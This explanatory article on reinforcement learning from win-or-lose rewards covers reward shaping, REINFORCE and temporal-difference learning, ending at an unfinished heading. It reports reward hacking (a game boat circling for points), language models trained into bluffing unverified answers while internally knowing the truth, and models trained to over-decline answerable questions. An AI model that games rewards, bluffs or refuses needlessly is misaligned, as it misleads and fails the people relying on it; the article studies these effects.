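# Reinforcement learning from win-or-lose rewards: how it produces complex behaviour and when that behaviour is unwanted

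## What it means to learn from wins and losses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure then adjusts the program so that it tends to collect more reward next time. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board games, control machines and answer mathematics questions. Designers can base the reward on almost anything they can compute. One of the simplest choices is to reward only the final result, giving 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

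A game of Go can run past two hundred moves, and its result gives a program only one fact to learn from. Even so, in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that the company DeepMind had trained partly on the results of games, beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1. Plaat (2020) recounts in *Learning to Play* that experts had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away. Training on results has also produced programs that win in ways nobody wanted. A toy example can introduce a few terms that help explain both outcomes.

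### A corridor of five squares

In a simple example, a corridor has five squares, labelled A to E from left to right. A walker starts on C, the middle square, and moves one square left or right at each step. Stepping off the right end is a win and gives a reward of 1. Stepping off the left end is a loss and gives a reward of 0, as does every other step.

The walker's square is the *state*, and a step left or right is an *action*. In a board game, Plaat writes, the state is the position and the action is the move. A state has to contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. In the corridor, the square is enough. In chess, the pieces on the board are not quite the whole state, because the fifty-move rule depends on how long ago someone last captured a piece or moved a pawn.

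A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It can be fixed ("always step right") or give probabilities ("step right two times in three"). In practice the policy is usually a neural network, because a table with a row for every chess position would be too large to write out. An *episode* is one complete walk from C to either exit.

The *reward* is the number the learner receives after a single step, and the *return* is the total over the rest of the episode. Many designers *discount* later rewards, shrinking them before adding them up. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the next reward. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, offers three readings of γ. The learner may give more weight to rewards that come soon. The episode may have a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of breaking off at any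 step, so a distant reward may never arrive. Finally, γ may be a technical device that makes learning less noisy, which Jensen thinks fits best with the general practice of evaluating the finished system without discounting. For chess and Go, Plaat sets γ to 1, so a win on move 200 is worth as much as a win on move 30.

The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. In the corridor, with γ = 1 and rewards of 0 and 1, the expected return equals the chance of winning.

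Suppose the walker moves left or right with equal chance at every step. From B it moves to A or C, so the value of B is the average of the values of A and C. The same rule holds for every position, counting the left exit as 0 and the right exit as 1. If each value is the average of its neighbours, the values are evenly spaced. There are six steps from 0 to 1, so the values of A to E are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

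Now change the policy and leave the corridor alone.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right at random | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Right two times in three | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always right, with γ = 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

A modest preference for moving right triples the chance of winning from A. The value of a square therefore depends on how the player moves from there, and a position that is nearly hopeless for a beginner may be comfortable for an expert. Jensen shows the same effect in a larger grid with a cliff, where the reward is −100 for falling off the cliff, 50 for reaching the goal, and −1 for any other step. Under a random policy, squares near the cliff have low values even when the goal is close, because random moves often lead to a fall, whereas under the best policy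 every square has a high value.

The last row of the table shows the effect of discounting. Without it, a policy that always wins has a value of 1 everywhere, however long it takes. For example, a walker that always steps right, except on D, where it turns back 99 times in 100, never loses, but from C it takes 201 steps on average instead of the three it would take by the direct route. Its undiscounted return is the same as that of a walker that goes directly. With γ = 0.9, the slow walker gets a much lower value than the direct one, but the values in that row are no longer chances of winning, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to read them that way.

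Plaat uses a slightly different convention for board games, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. If there are no draws, a winning chance of p becomes a value of 2p − 1. For the random walker, C then has a value of 0 and A has −2/3, and the squares still rank in the same order.

### Sparse, binary and dense rewards

Researchers use three words for rewards like these and often mix them up. A *binary* reward has two possible values. A *sparse* reward stays at one uninformative value, normally zero, at almost every step. A *dense* reward gives useful feedback at most steps. "Binary" describes how many values the reward can take, while "sparse" and "dense" describe how often it gives useful feedback, so a binary reward can be either sparse or dense, as can a reward with more than two values.

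| | Two values | Many values |
|---|---|---|
| News only at the end | 1 off the right end, 0 off the left | 0 off the left end; off the right, a score that is higher for a shorter walk |
| News at every step | 1 for each step right, 0 for each step left | After each step, the fraction of the corridor already behind the walker |

The top left cell is the *binary outcome reward*, the win-or-lose signal proper.

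The combination in the top right cell is common in the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes a whole text and then receives one score, which reflects what human judges prefer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons why such a sparse reward works so well there. The first is that training can carry the final score back to every earlier step of the text. The second is that human feedback is typically informative and accurate. This second reason depends on the judges, so it could fail even if the timing of the reward stayed the same.

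*Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) uses the terms "dense" and "sparse" more loosely. It trains language models to put the pieces of a document back in order, and calls a reward "dense" if it gives partial credit for a partly correct order and "sparse" if it gives 1 for a perfect order and 0 for anything else. Both rewards grade a finished answer, so the experiment compares a reward that can take many values with one that can take only two. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached similar scores with either reward, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M did significantly worse with the sparse one. The paper hypothesizes that this was because positive rewards were too rare, which made training unstable.

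Counting non-zero rewards can mislead, because a scheme may be sparse even when every step has a non-zero reward. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the task is to turn a crystal to a target orientation, describes as sparse a scheme that gives −1 for every step and 100 on arrival. The label is still fair, since a penalty that never varies cannot show whether the last turn was in the right direction. Training was slower with this scheme than with a dense one that took account of each turn's direction and size, but it reached the same level of performance. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) uses "sparse, binary" for a signal that takes one value when a plant is within tolerance of its target and another when it is not. The controller receives this signal at every step, but how often the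 signal is informative depends on how often the controller gets near the target.

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) gives a cleaner definition of sparsity. The base level is the reward that most moves earn, which need not be zero, and the reward density is the share of possible moves that earn more than that. A task is sparse if its density is above zero but far below one. The corridor has ten possible moves, two from each square, and only the step right from E earns a reward, so its density is 1/10. The definition has no cut-off by design, because it is meant for comparing tasks.

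*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* also argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to difficulty, and the corridor supports this. When the corridor is lengthened to 99 squares, the density drops to 1/198, but a random walker starting in the middle still wins half its episodes. The average walk grows from 9 steps to 2,500, so many more decisions share one result.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) also objects to counting rewards. Among other things, it proposes checking whether the immediate reward ranks the available actions correctly. On E it does, because a step right gives a reward of 1 and a step left gives 0. On the other four squares both steps give 0, so the immediate reward provides no reason to prefer either.

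How much a policy learns from a win-or-lose reward depends heavily on how often it already wins. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video-generating model on puzzles using only a 0-or-1 reward for success. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1% of the time, success rose to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots with lines, the model almost never received a 1, and its success rate barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.5%.

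### A grade without a correction

Most machine learning is *supervised*, which means the program studies examples that someone has labelled with the correct answer. In the corridor, a supervisor would label each of the five squares "right", and the walker would need to see each label only once. Jensen makes the same distinction between learning from explicit demonstration and learning from reward signals.

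A win or a loss is a single result for the whole attempt. If the walker goes from C to B, back to C, then to D, to E and out, it wins and the reward is 1. The first step was a mistake, but the reward doesn't distinguish it from the four good steps that followed. Similarly, a single loss shows that the attempt went badly, but not which step to change or whether another step would have been better. The feedback also covers only the steps the walker took. A supervised label for E is "right" whichever way the walker steps, but a walker learning from wins and losses will never learn that stepping right from E wins if it never does so.

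Bits give a rough measure of the gap. A result with two equally likely outcomes carries one bit of information, and the random walker takes nine steps on average to get it. A supervisor who marked each of those steps right or wrong could supply up to nine bits. The information in each result also changes with the policy. A walker that steps right two times in three wins from C eight times in nine, and because a win is then mostly expected, the average result carries only about half a bit. A walker that always wins, or always loses, gets no information from another result. Results carry the most information when the outcome is most uncertain, and uncertainty about the outcome is also roughly what separates the mazes from FlowFree. Update rules turn this information into changes in particular decisions, and they differ a good deal in how much they get out of each result.

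### Why designers use it anyway

Win-or-lose rewards are attractive because a win is easy to define. The rules of chess already specify checkmate, and a short program can detect it without error or help from an expert. Whether White stands better on move 20 is a matter of opinion, so a designer who rewards good positions has to write down an opinion that may be wrong. Supervised learning has a similar weakness, since someone must know the correct move before anyone can label it.

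In games there is also a reason why the final result is enough in principle. Plaat describes a game as a tree, with the starting position at the root and the finished games at the tips. If each tip is labelled won, lost or drawn, working backwards gives the value of every position, assuming that each player always picks the branch that is best for that player. A player who knew these values could play perfectly. But the tree for chess or Go is far too large to work through, so a learner has to estimate the values from samples.

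The other attraction of rewarding only the result is that it leaves the method open. The reward in the bottom left of the second table, which gives 1 for each step to the right, can encourage pacing. A walker that goes straight from C to the exit gets 3, while one that paces between C and D for a hundred steps before leaving gets 53. Similarly, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces could learn to take pieces and lose games. A reward given only for winning avoids both problems because it doesn't count captures or steps to the right. The *Survey and Tutorial* warns that in control tasks, adding denser rewards can make learning easier but may also create false optima or bias the policy towards inferior strategies.

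Rewarding only the result leaves a program free to discover new ways to play. Plaat reports that commentators found several of AlphaGo's moves highly surprising, that some called them beautiful, and that human players now study its games for ideas. Learning from results doesn't fully explain these moves, because AlphaGo also learned from human games. But a reward based on accepted good style would have discouraged them.

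The same freedom allows solutions that the designer would have ruled out if they had thought of them. The walker that wanders for 201 steps still wins every time. In Jensen's cliff grid, the best policy takes the shortest route that avoids the drop, because each extra step subtracts 1 from the total reward and keeping a safe distance adds nothing. That route is sensible in a simulation where every step lands where it should, but much less so for a machine that sometimes slips. In both cases the program does the task. When a program collects the reward without doing the task at all, researchers call it reward hacking.

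## Deciding what counts as a win

A designer who wants a program to win has to decide what else, if anything, to reward. They can give no reward until the end, or add smaller rewards for things that tend to go with winning, such as taking a piece or getting nearer to a target. Adding these smaller rewards is called reward shaping, a name borrowed from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to the behaviour they want.

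A designer who gives the reward only at the end doesn't need to know the right moves. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article on teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, points out that a program can therefore learn to solve problems that no human knows how to solve. But learning is slow, which Randløv attributes partly to how little feedback the program gets.

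Her main example is a simulated bicycle ridden by a program that was punished for falling over and received no other feedback. At each step the program read how far the bicycle was leaning, how that lean was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. In one run, the longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. On average, the program fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

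A single punishment was enough here partly because an untrained rider falls almost at once, so each attempt produced a result quickly. The program also rated situations partly by how soon punishment was likely to follow, so a ten-second ride already counted as better than a two-second one.

### The bicycle and the boat

Riding to a particular place is harder. A program that steers more or less at random may never reach a distant goal, and then it learns nothing from a reward for arriving. Better exploration or shaping can help. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) first tried a form of shaping that rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their report that the bicycle rode in circles with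 a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The bicycle circles because it collects rewards on the half of each lap that brings it closer to the goal and loses none on the half that takes it away. If the goal is distant, each lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius earns rewards for about 100 metres of progress. The walker in the corridor paced between C and D because of the same mistake in the rewards.

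OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat that did something similar in a computer game, CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, and OpenAI trained its program on the points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players.

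DeepMind (2020) presents the boat as a case of shaping, in which rewards for hitting blocks changed the best policy from racing to circling. That description is slightly odd, since by OpenAI's account the points were the whole reward, not a supplement to a reward for finishing. Either way, the boat is poor evidence against sparse rewards, because its reward was dense and the points were a bad measure of how well it raced. A reward of 1 for finishing first would have given the boat nothing for circling in the lagoon. But the boat might also have learned nothing from that reward if none of its early attempts won the race.

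OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, having people rate the program's attempts, or training on many similar games in the hope that the program would infer the usual goal of a race. Each method adds information that was missing from the points, though OpenAI warns that these methods may have their own faults.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

The bicycle and the boat could both return to where they started with a profit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that makes this impossible. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any guess at how promising that state is. A move from s to the next state, s′, then earns an extra reward of

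γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary one. With γ = 1, this is simply the rise or fall in potential. The theorem states that every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and vice versa.

To see why, take an episode that runs through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to sₙ. Discount the extra rewards in the usual way and add them up:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

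The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second. The same happens to every later potential except the last, so the sum collapses like a telescope to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen instead derives this result from the equation that links each state's value to the values of the states after it, and adds that the shift is the same for bad policies as for good ones, so a nearly best policy remains nearly best.

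In the corridor, let the potentials of A to E be 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, which are the random walker's chances of winning from each position, and let both exits have a potential of 0. With γ = 1, every step to the right now gives a reward of 1/6. This includes the last step, where the walker receives 1 for winning, minus E's potential of 5/6. Every step to the left gives a reward of −1/6. The walker gets useful feedback at each step but gains nothing by pacing back and forth.

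| Walk from C | Win-or-lose reward | 1 for each step right | Win-or-lose plus potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight out on the right | 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 100 steps between C and D, then out on the right | 1 | 53 | 1/2 |
| Straight out on the left | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 100 steps between C and D, then out on the left | 0 | 50 | −1/2 |

Under the rewards in the middle column, a walker that paces and then loses scores 50, far more than one that wins directly. The rewards in the last column restore the original order.

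The guarantee holds only if the potential depends on the state alone and the extra reward uses the same γ as the return. When episodes stop at a win or a loss, the final states must also have a potential of zero. Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and its potential equals its lead in material. On the last move, it loses all the extra reward it gained by being ahead. If it could keep that reward, losing with an extra queen might score better than winning without one. When γ is 1, every policy must also eventually reach an end. A walker that paces for ever breaks this condition, but any γ below 1 removes the problem.

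Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any change that lacks the potential form can make a worse policy look best in some task. A designer who knows more about the particular task may have more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of harmless changes for each task. A designer without that knowledge can quickly test the shaping by adding up the extra rewards around a loop. With γ = 1, if the program can return to exactly the same state with a net gain in extra reward, the shaping isn't potential-based. The bicycle's and the boat's rewards both fail this test on every lap.

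The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how fast a program will find it. A poor potential can slow learning by leading the program the wrong way for a long time. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, this potential gives every step to the right a reward of exactly 0 and every step to the left a loss of at least 0.14, so a walker could play perfectly by looking one step ahead.

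A designer who had that value function would not need to train anything, so in practice they have to estimate it. One test problem in Klassen's slides is a grid where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one, with a penalty of 1 per step. A reasonable estimate of a square's value is minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In a second version, the program has to collect numbered flags in order, and the estimate depends on how many it already holds. These estimates require some knowledge of the task, but much less than a full solution would, and a mistake in them cannot change which policy is best.

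### OpenAI Five

Designers often use extra rewards with no such guarantee, sometimes with very good results. OpenAI Five was a program for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program acted on every fourth frame, so it made around 20,000 decisions before the game ended. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say they aimed to maximise the chance of beating professional players. Their reward also covered events such as characters dying and the collection of resources. Team members who knew the game chose these signals at the start and made only minor changes later. Berner and colleagues report that the extra signals were important for successful training.

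They also subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own. Otherwise, two copies of the program could both earn high rewards by gathering gold without fighting. The subtraction cancels any gain the two teams share, so a team is rewarded only for doing better than its opponents.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. It then played 7,257 public games and won 99.4% of them. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, but the program still won 99.0% of the games that people played to the end. The match had some restrictions, including a pool of 17 heroes instead of 117, and hand-written scripts handled a few tasks, such as choosing the order in which to buy items. Even so, the extra rewards do not seem to have led the program far from the goal of winning.

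*Gym-μRTS* (2021), which trained programs to play a small strategy game with a similar reward, notes that in both systems a program could still earn more from the extras than from winning. In its own scheme a win was worth 10 and each new combat unit 4, so three units were worth more than a win. A larger reward for winning would reduce the risk, but *Gym-μRTS* avoided very large rewards because anecdotal evidence suggested that they make learning worse. It also recorded plain results separately, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This is a sensible precaution for anyone who uses shaping, because a program that collects extras instead of winning will show a rising training reward but a flat win rate.

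### What a two-valued score leaves out

Rewarding only the result avoids these problems, but it discards information that a designer may care about, most clearly the margin of victory. Suppose a Go program can choose between two plans. A cautious plan wins by half a point 99% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. An ambitious plan wins by 20 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 5. The cautious plan has the higher average reward if a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0 (0.99 against 0.90), but the ambitious plan's is far higher if the reward is the margin in points (17.5 against 0.49).

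AlphaGo often won by narrow margins, as one would expect from a program whose training rewarded all wins equally. A small lead late in the game was therefore not a sign that it was struggling. Rewarding all wins equally hardly matters in Go, because the rules don't reward a bigger win either. It matters much more in medicine, where a reward for survival alone is the same for a full recovery as for survival with severe disability.

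A two-valued score also treats all losses as equal. Once every available move leads to defeat, all moves have a value of 0, so the program has no reason to prefer a close loss to a rout. The same happens when a language model writes code and the reward depends on passing every test. Code that passes nine tests out of ten earns as much as code that passes none. The evidence for giving partial credit instead is mixed. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues from the same year in which credit for passing some of the tests sped up early learning without reliably raising the final pass rate.

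### When guessing pays

Treating all failures alike is a particular problem for programs that answer questions, because a wrong answer then scores the same as "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If a language model has a 20% chance of getting a question right, guessing scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so this reward trains a model never to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues made this point about language models in 2025.

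The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost something. Let the penalty be λ, so that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns

p − λ(1 − p)

on average. This is above zero only if λ is less than p/(1 − p). For the 20% guess the break-even penalty is 0.25, and anything larger makes "I don't know" the better choice. In other words, the designer who picks a penalty also picks how confident the model should be before it answers. The rule is much older than language models, and Bottman and Oblomkov trace it to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should decline to classify.

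| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Average reward for a 20% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 |

Training doesn't follow this table neatly. Bottman and Oblomkov applied such penalties to a small model that got about 70% of its grade-school maths answers right, for which the break-even penalty is about 2.3. The model kept answering with a penalty of roughly 3, but with a penalty of roughly 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of the questions. Even at that higher penalty, the model would score better on average by answering any question it gets right more than nine times in ten, and grade-school problems presumably include some of those. So the model seems to have learned to decline in general, when the designer would have wanted it to judge each question. This rests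 on very few runs, but Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) saw something similar, with excess caution that was temporary under one penalty and permanent under a harsher one.

Another approach is to change the questions. Song and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline maths problems that have no answer. They reversed this by adding such problems to the training and rewarding refusal only on those.

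### When a model learns to bluff

A penalty for wrong answers works only if a checker can recognise them. Bottman and Oblomkov mainly study what happens when the checker can verify only one of two possible answers. They ask a language model whether a short program is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it has to supply an input on which the program fails, and the checker can run the program to see whether it does. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because passing some tests doesn't prove that there are no bugs. Their reward therefore gives a fixed amount b for "correct" without checking, r for an input that makes the program fail, and 0 for one that doesn't. As a result, the model always receives b for bluffing, which means answering "correct" when the program is buggy.

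Let p now be the chance that the model finds a working input when it tries. An honest attempt earns pr on average and the bluff earns b, so honesty should survive training if pr is greater than b. One of their code models started with a p of 0.735. If b is 1, r has to be more than 1.36 for honesty to earn more than the bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on both sides of this line, in seven set-ups that covered code, logic puzzles and the maths questions above. They counted a run as collapsed if, at the end, the model gave the honest answer at most 20% of the time. No run above the line collapsed. But for code, the experiments show only roughly where the line is. Runs at 0.95 collapsed and runs at 2 did not, while at 1.25 the share of honest answers fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training stopped.

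The early fall happens because the training set also contains correct programs, for which "correct" is the right answer. While the model is learning to give that answer, it also gives it for buggy programs. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a code model at 1.25 on buggy programs alone, the fall disappeared, but by step 30 the model was calling every correct program buggy.

Just below the line, the outcome depends on whether the model gets better at the task before it settles into bluffing. In the logic puzzles, the model has to say whether a statement follows from given rules, and an honest "no" must include a list of everything that does follow. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier puzzles, all four runs drifted towards bluffing and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest, because the model's lists had become accurate enough that honesty brought more reward than bluffing. A control experiment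 showed that two rewards with the same starting average can lead to opposite behaviour. It replaced the reward for an honest "no" with a lottery whose chance of winning equalled the model's starting success rate. Better lists therefore did not increase the reward, and honesty collapsed in every control run below the line.

The collapsed models' internal activity still distinguished true statements from false ones. Before the training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity on the easier puzzles, to predict whether a statement follows from the puzzle. In ten models that later collapsed, the same classifier still ranked a random pair of statements, one that follows and one that doesn't, correctly 92% to 99% of the time. This is good evidence for calling the behaviour bluffing, at least on these puzzles.

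Rewarding the honest answer far more isn't a safe solution. At a ratio of 3, the two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for checked answers and cutting it once the model's success rate has risen enough to keep pr/b above 1. On the harder puzzles, three runs that began this way stayed at least 67% honest after the cut. Three runs that had the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and recovered to no more than 47% by the end of training.

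## How one result changes many decisions

The walker that went from C to B and back before leaving on the right won despite its bad first step. Researchers call the problem of dividing credit among such steps *credit assignment*. A single result cannot settle it because, as Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpikeCredit*, many step-by-step explanations fit the same final outcome. The simplest algorithms change the policy slightly after each result without explaining it. These changes are often partly in the wrong direction, and the algorithms rely on the mistakes cancelling out over many episodes.

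### Every step of a win becomes more likely

The best-known algorithm of this kind is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. Let P(τ) be the probability that the policy produces a particular episode τ, and R(τ) the result of that episode. The expected result is then a sum over all possible episodes:

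J = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

To improve the policy, the learner needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. The result of a given episode doesn't depend on θ, so only P changes. By the chain rule, ∇P = P ∇log P, which gives

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ)

This is an average over episodes, so the learner can estimate it by playing some and averaging R ∇log P. The probability of an episode is a product of the probabilities of each action and of each response from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's responses drop out because θ doesn't affect them. For an episode with T decisions, this leaves

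∇J = average of R × [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_T|s_T)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. Each term in the bracket is a push that makes one action more likely. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, give the general version, which multiplies each push by the rewards that come after that action. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every push has the same multiplier. With rewards of 1 and 0, a win therefore makes every action in the episode more likely, good or bad, and a loss changes nothing.

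Suppose the policy has one number θ for each square of the corridor and steps right from that square with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When the walker is equally likely to go either way, each step right in a winning walk raises that square's θ by ½, and each step left lowers it by ½. The learner multiplies these changes by a small step size before applying them. In the walk that goes from C to B and back before continuing right to the win, θ rises by ½ for B, D and E, and the two steps from C cancel out. In a game whose positions never recur, nothing in the same episode would cancel the push towards the bad move.

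Other episodes have to do that. A random walker wins two-thirds of the walks that start with a step right and one-third of those that start with a step left. Half of all walks start each way, so the average push from the first step is

½ × ⅔ × ½ − ½ × ⅓ × ½ = 1/12

towards the right. Good actions gain on bad ones because they turn up more often in wins. But any single episode gives a push of +½, −½ or 0, so the learner has to average several before the 1/12 stands out. Averaging n episodes divides the typical error by √n, and it takes 17 episodes for the error to shrink to the size of the push itself.

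In a corridor of 99 squares, it takes 4,999. The first step from the middle now changes the chance of winning by only two percentage points, from 49% to 51%, while the result still swings between 0 and 1. About 2,500 steps share that swing, so each decision explains much less of it. The update as a whole also gets noisier, because the bracket has one term for each decision and the random part of the sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions.

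### Subtracting what was expected

REINFORCE in this form learns only from wins, which is inefficient for a policy that usually wins. If the policy wins 90% of the time, most updates reinforce whatever it happened to do, and the rare losses, which are more informative, have no effect. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* b from each result R and scale the update by the difference, R − b, called the *advantage*. With a baseline of 0.9, the advantage is 0.1 for a win and −0.9 for a loss, so a loss now makes the actions that led to it noticeably less likely.

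Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of the available actions always add up to 1, whatever θ is, so in any state

Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

If every action had the same multiplier regardless of the result, the pushes would cancel on average. The baseline b contributes such a multiplier, so on average it adds b × 0 = 0. This holds even if the baseline varies from state to state, as long as it doesn't depend on which action the policy picks.

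With b = ½, the random walker's first step now gives a push towards the right of +¼ if the walker steps right and wins or steps left and loses, and −¼ otherwise. The average push is still 1/12, but the pushes vary less, so half as many episodes are enough.

| | 5 squares | 99 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a random walk | 9 steps | 2,500 steps |
| Effect of the first step on the chance of winning | 33 points | 2 points |
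| Episodes needed without a baseline | 17 | 4,999 |
| Episodes needed with a baseline of ½ | 8 | 2,499 |

The proof covers the average of the exact gradient, and an algorithm that only approximates that gradient may behave differently. Patel and colleagues analysed a simplified algorithm, related to REINFORCE, in which the pushes don't average to zero. In that algorithm, a penalty for failed episodes, which works much like a baseline, could leave the learner stuck with a poor policy.

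A single baseline for the whole episode still treats all its steps alike. The value function improves on this by giving each state its own baseline. When a random walker wins from A, where its chance of winning was 1/6, the advantage is 5/6, but a win from E, where its chance was 5/6, has an advantage of only 1/6. The learner starts without these values, so it has to estimate them from results too.

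### Updating values along the way

One way to estimate values is the *Monte Carlo* method, which waits for the episode to end and then moves the value of every state visited towards the return G:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

Here α is the step size, the fraction of the error that each update corrects. *Temporal-difference learning* doesn't wait. After each step, it moves the old state's value towards the reward r just received plus the estimated value of the next state, s′:

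V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket is the *temporal-difference error*, which measures how much better or worse things look after the step than before it.

Suppose all five values in the corridor start at 0.5, α is 0.1 and γ is 1. The walker goes from C to B to A and out on the left. The first two steps bring no reward and lead to squares with the same estimated value, so their errors are zero. On the last step, the value falls from 0.5 to the exit's 0, so A drops by 0.1 × 0.5 to 0.45. A Monte Carlo update instead lowers A, B and C to 0.45, because the walk passed through all three. If the same losing walk happens twice more, the estimates change as follows.

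| Losing walks | A, temporal-difference | B, temporal-difference | C, temporal-difference | A, B and C, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4500 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.4500 |
| 2 | 0.4050 | 0.4950 | 0.5000 | 0.4050 |
| 3 | 0.3645 | 0.4860 | 0.4995 | 0.3645 |

The true value of C for a random walker is 0.5, so the Monte Carlo estimate is far off after three unlucky walks. The temporal-difference estimate has barely moved, because it depends on the estimates for B and D, which can include information from every walk through those squares. In simulations of this corridor, temporal-difference learning gets close to the true values in fewer walks than the Monte Carlo method. Nobody has proved that it's faster in general.

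It also has disadvantages. The effect of a loss spreads back only one square per walk here, which is slow in a long task, and any error in the value of A spreads to B. Many algorithms compromise by adding up the actual rewards over several steps and using an estimate for the rest.

Good estimates make credit assignment much easier. With the random walker's true values, the temporal-difference error is 1/6 for every step right and −1/6 for every step left. These errors equal the shaped rewards that the corridor had when its potentials were the random walker's chances of winning, but now the potentials are learned from results instead of supplied by the designer. The errors also telescope in the same way, so their sum over an episode is the final result minus the value of the starting square.

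If the learner uses these errors as advantages, the first step gives a push of 1/12 towards the right in every episode, whichever way the walker goes, so one episode gives the same push as the average of a thousand. The noise disappears completely only because the values are exact and the walker always moves in the direction it chooses, but even rough values can remove a lot of it. Algorithms that train a policy and a value function together are called *actor–critic* methods. One of them is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which was used to train OpenAI Five. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy.

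Yu and colleagues try to divide the final reward among the steps that led to it. They trained four simulated robots that received a single reward at the end of each episode. Their method scores each step from the internal activity of the policy network, turns the scores into fractions that add up to 1, and gives each step that fraction of the reward. On all four robots it beat a similar network that received the whole reward at the end, and on the swimming robot it scored more than twice as much as a network with rewards at every step. The final reward alone is not enough to check whether the fractions are right, so the method also uses measurements of the robot's movement to guide them. If those measurements have little to do with success, the fractions could be badly wrong.

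### Comparing attempts at the same question

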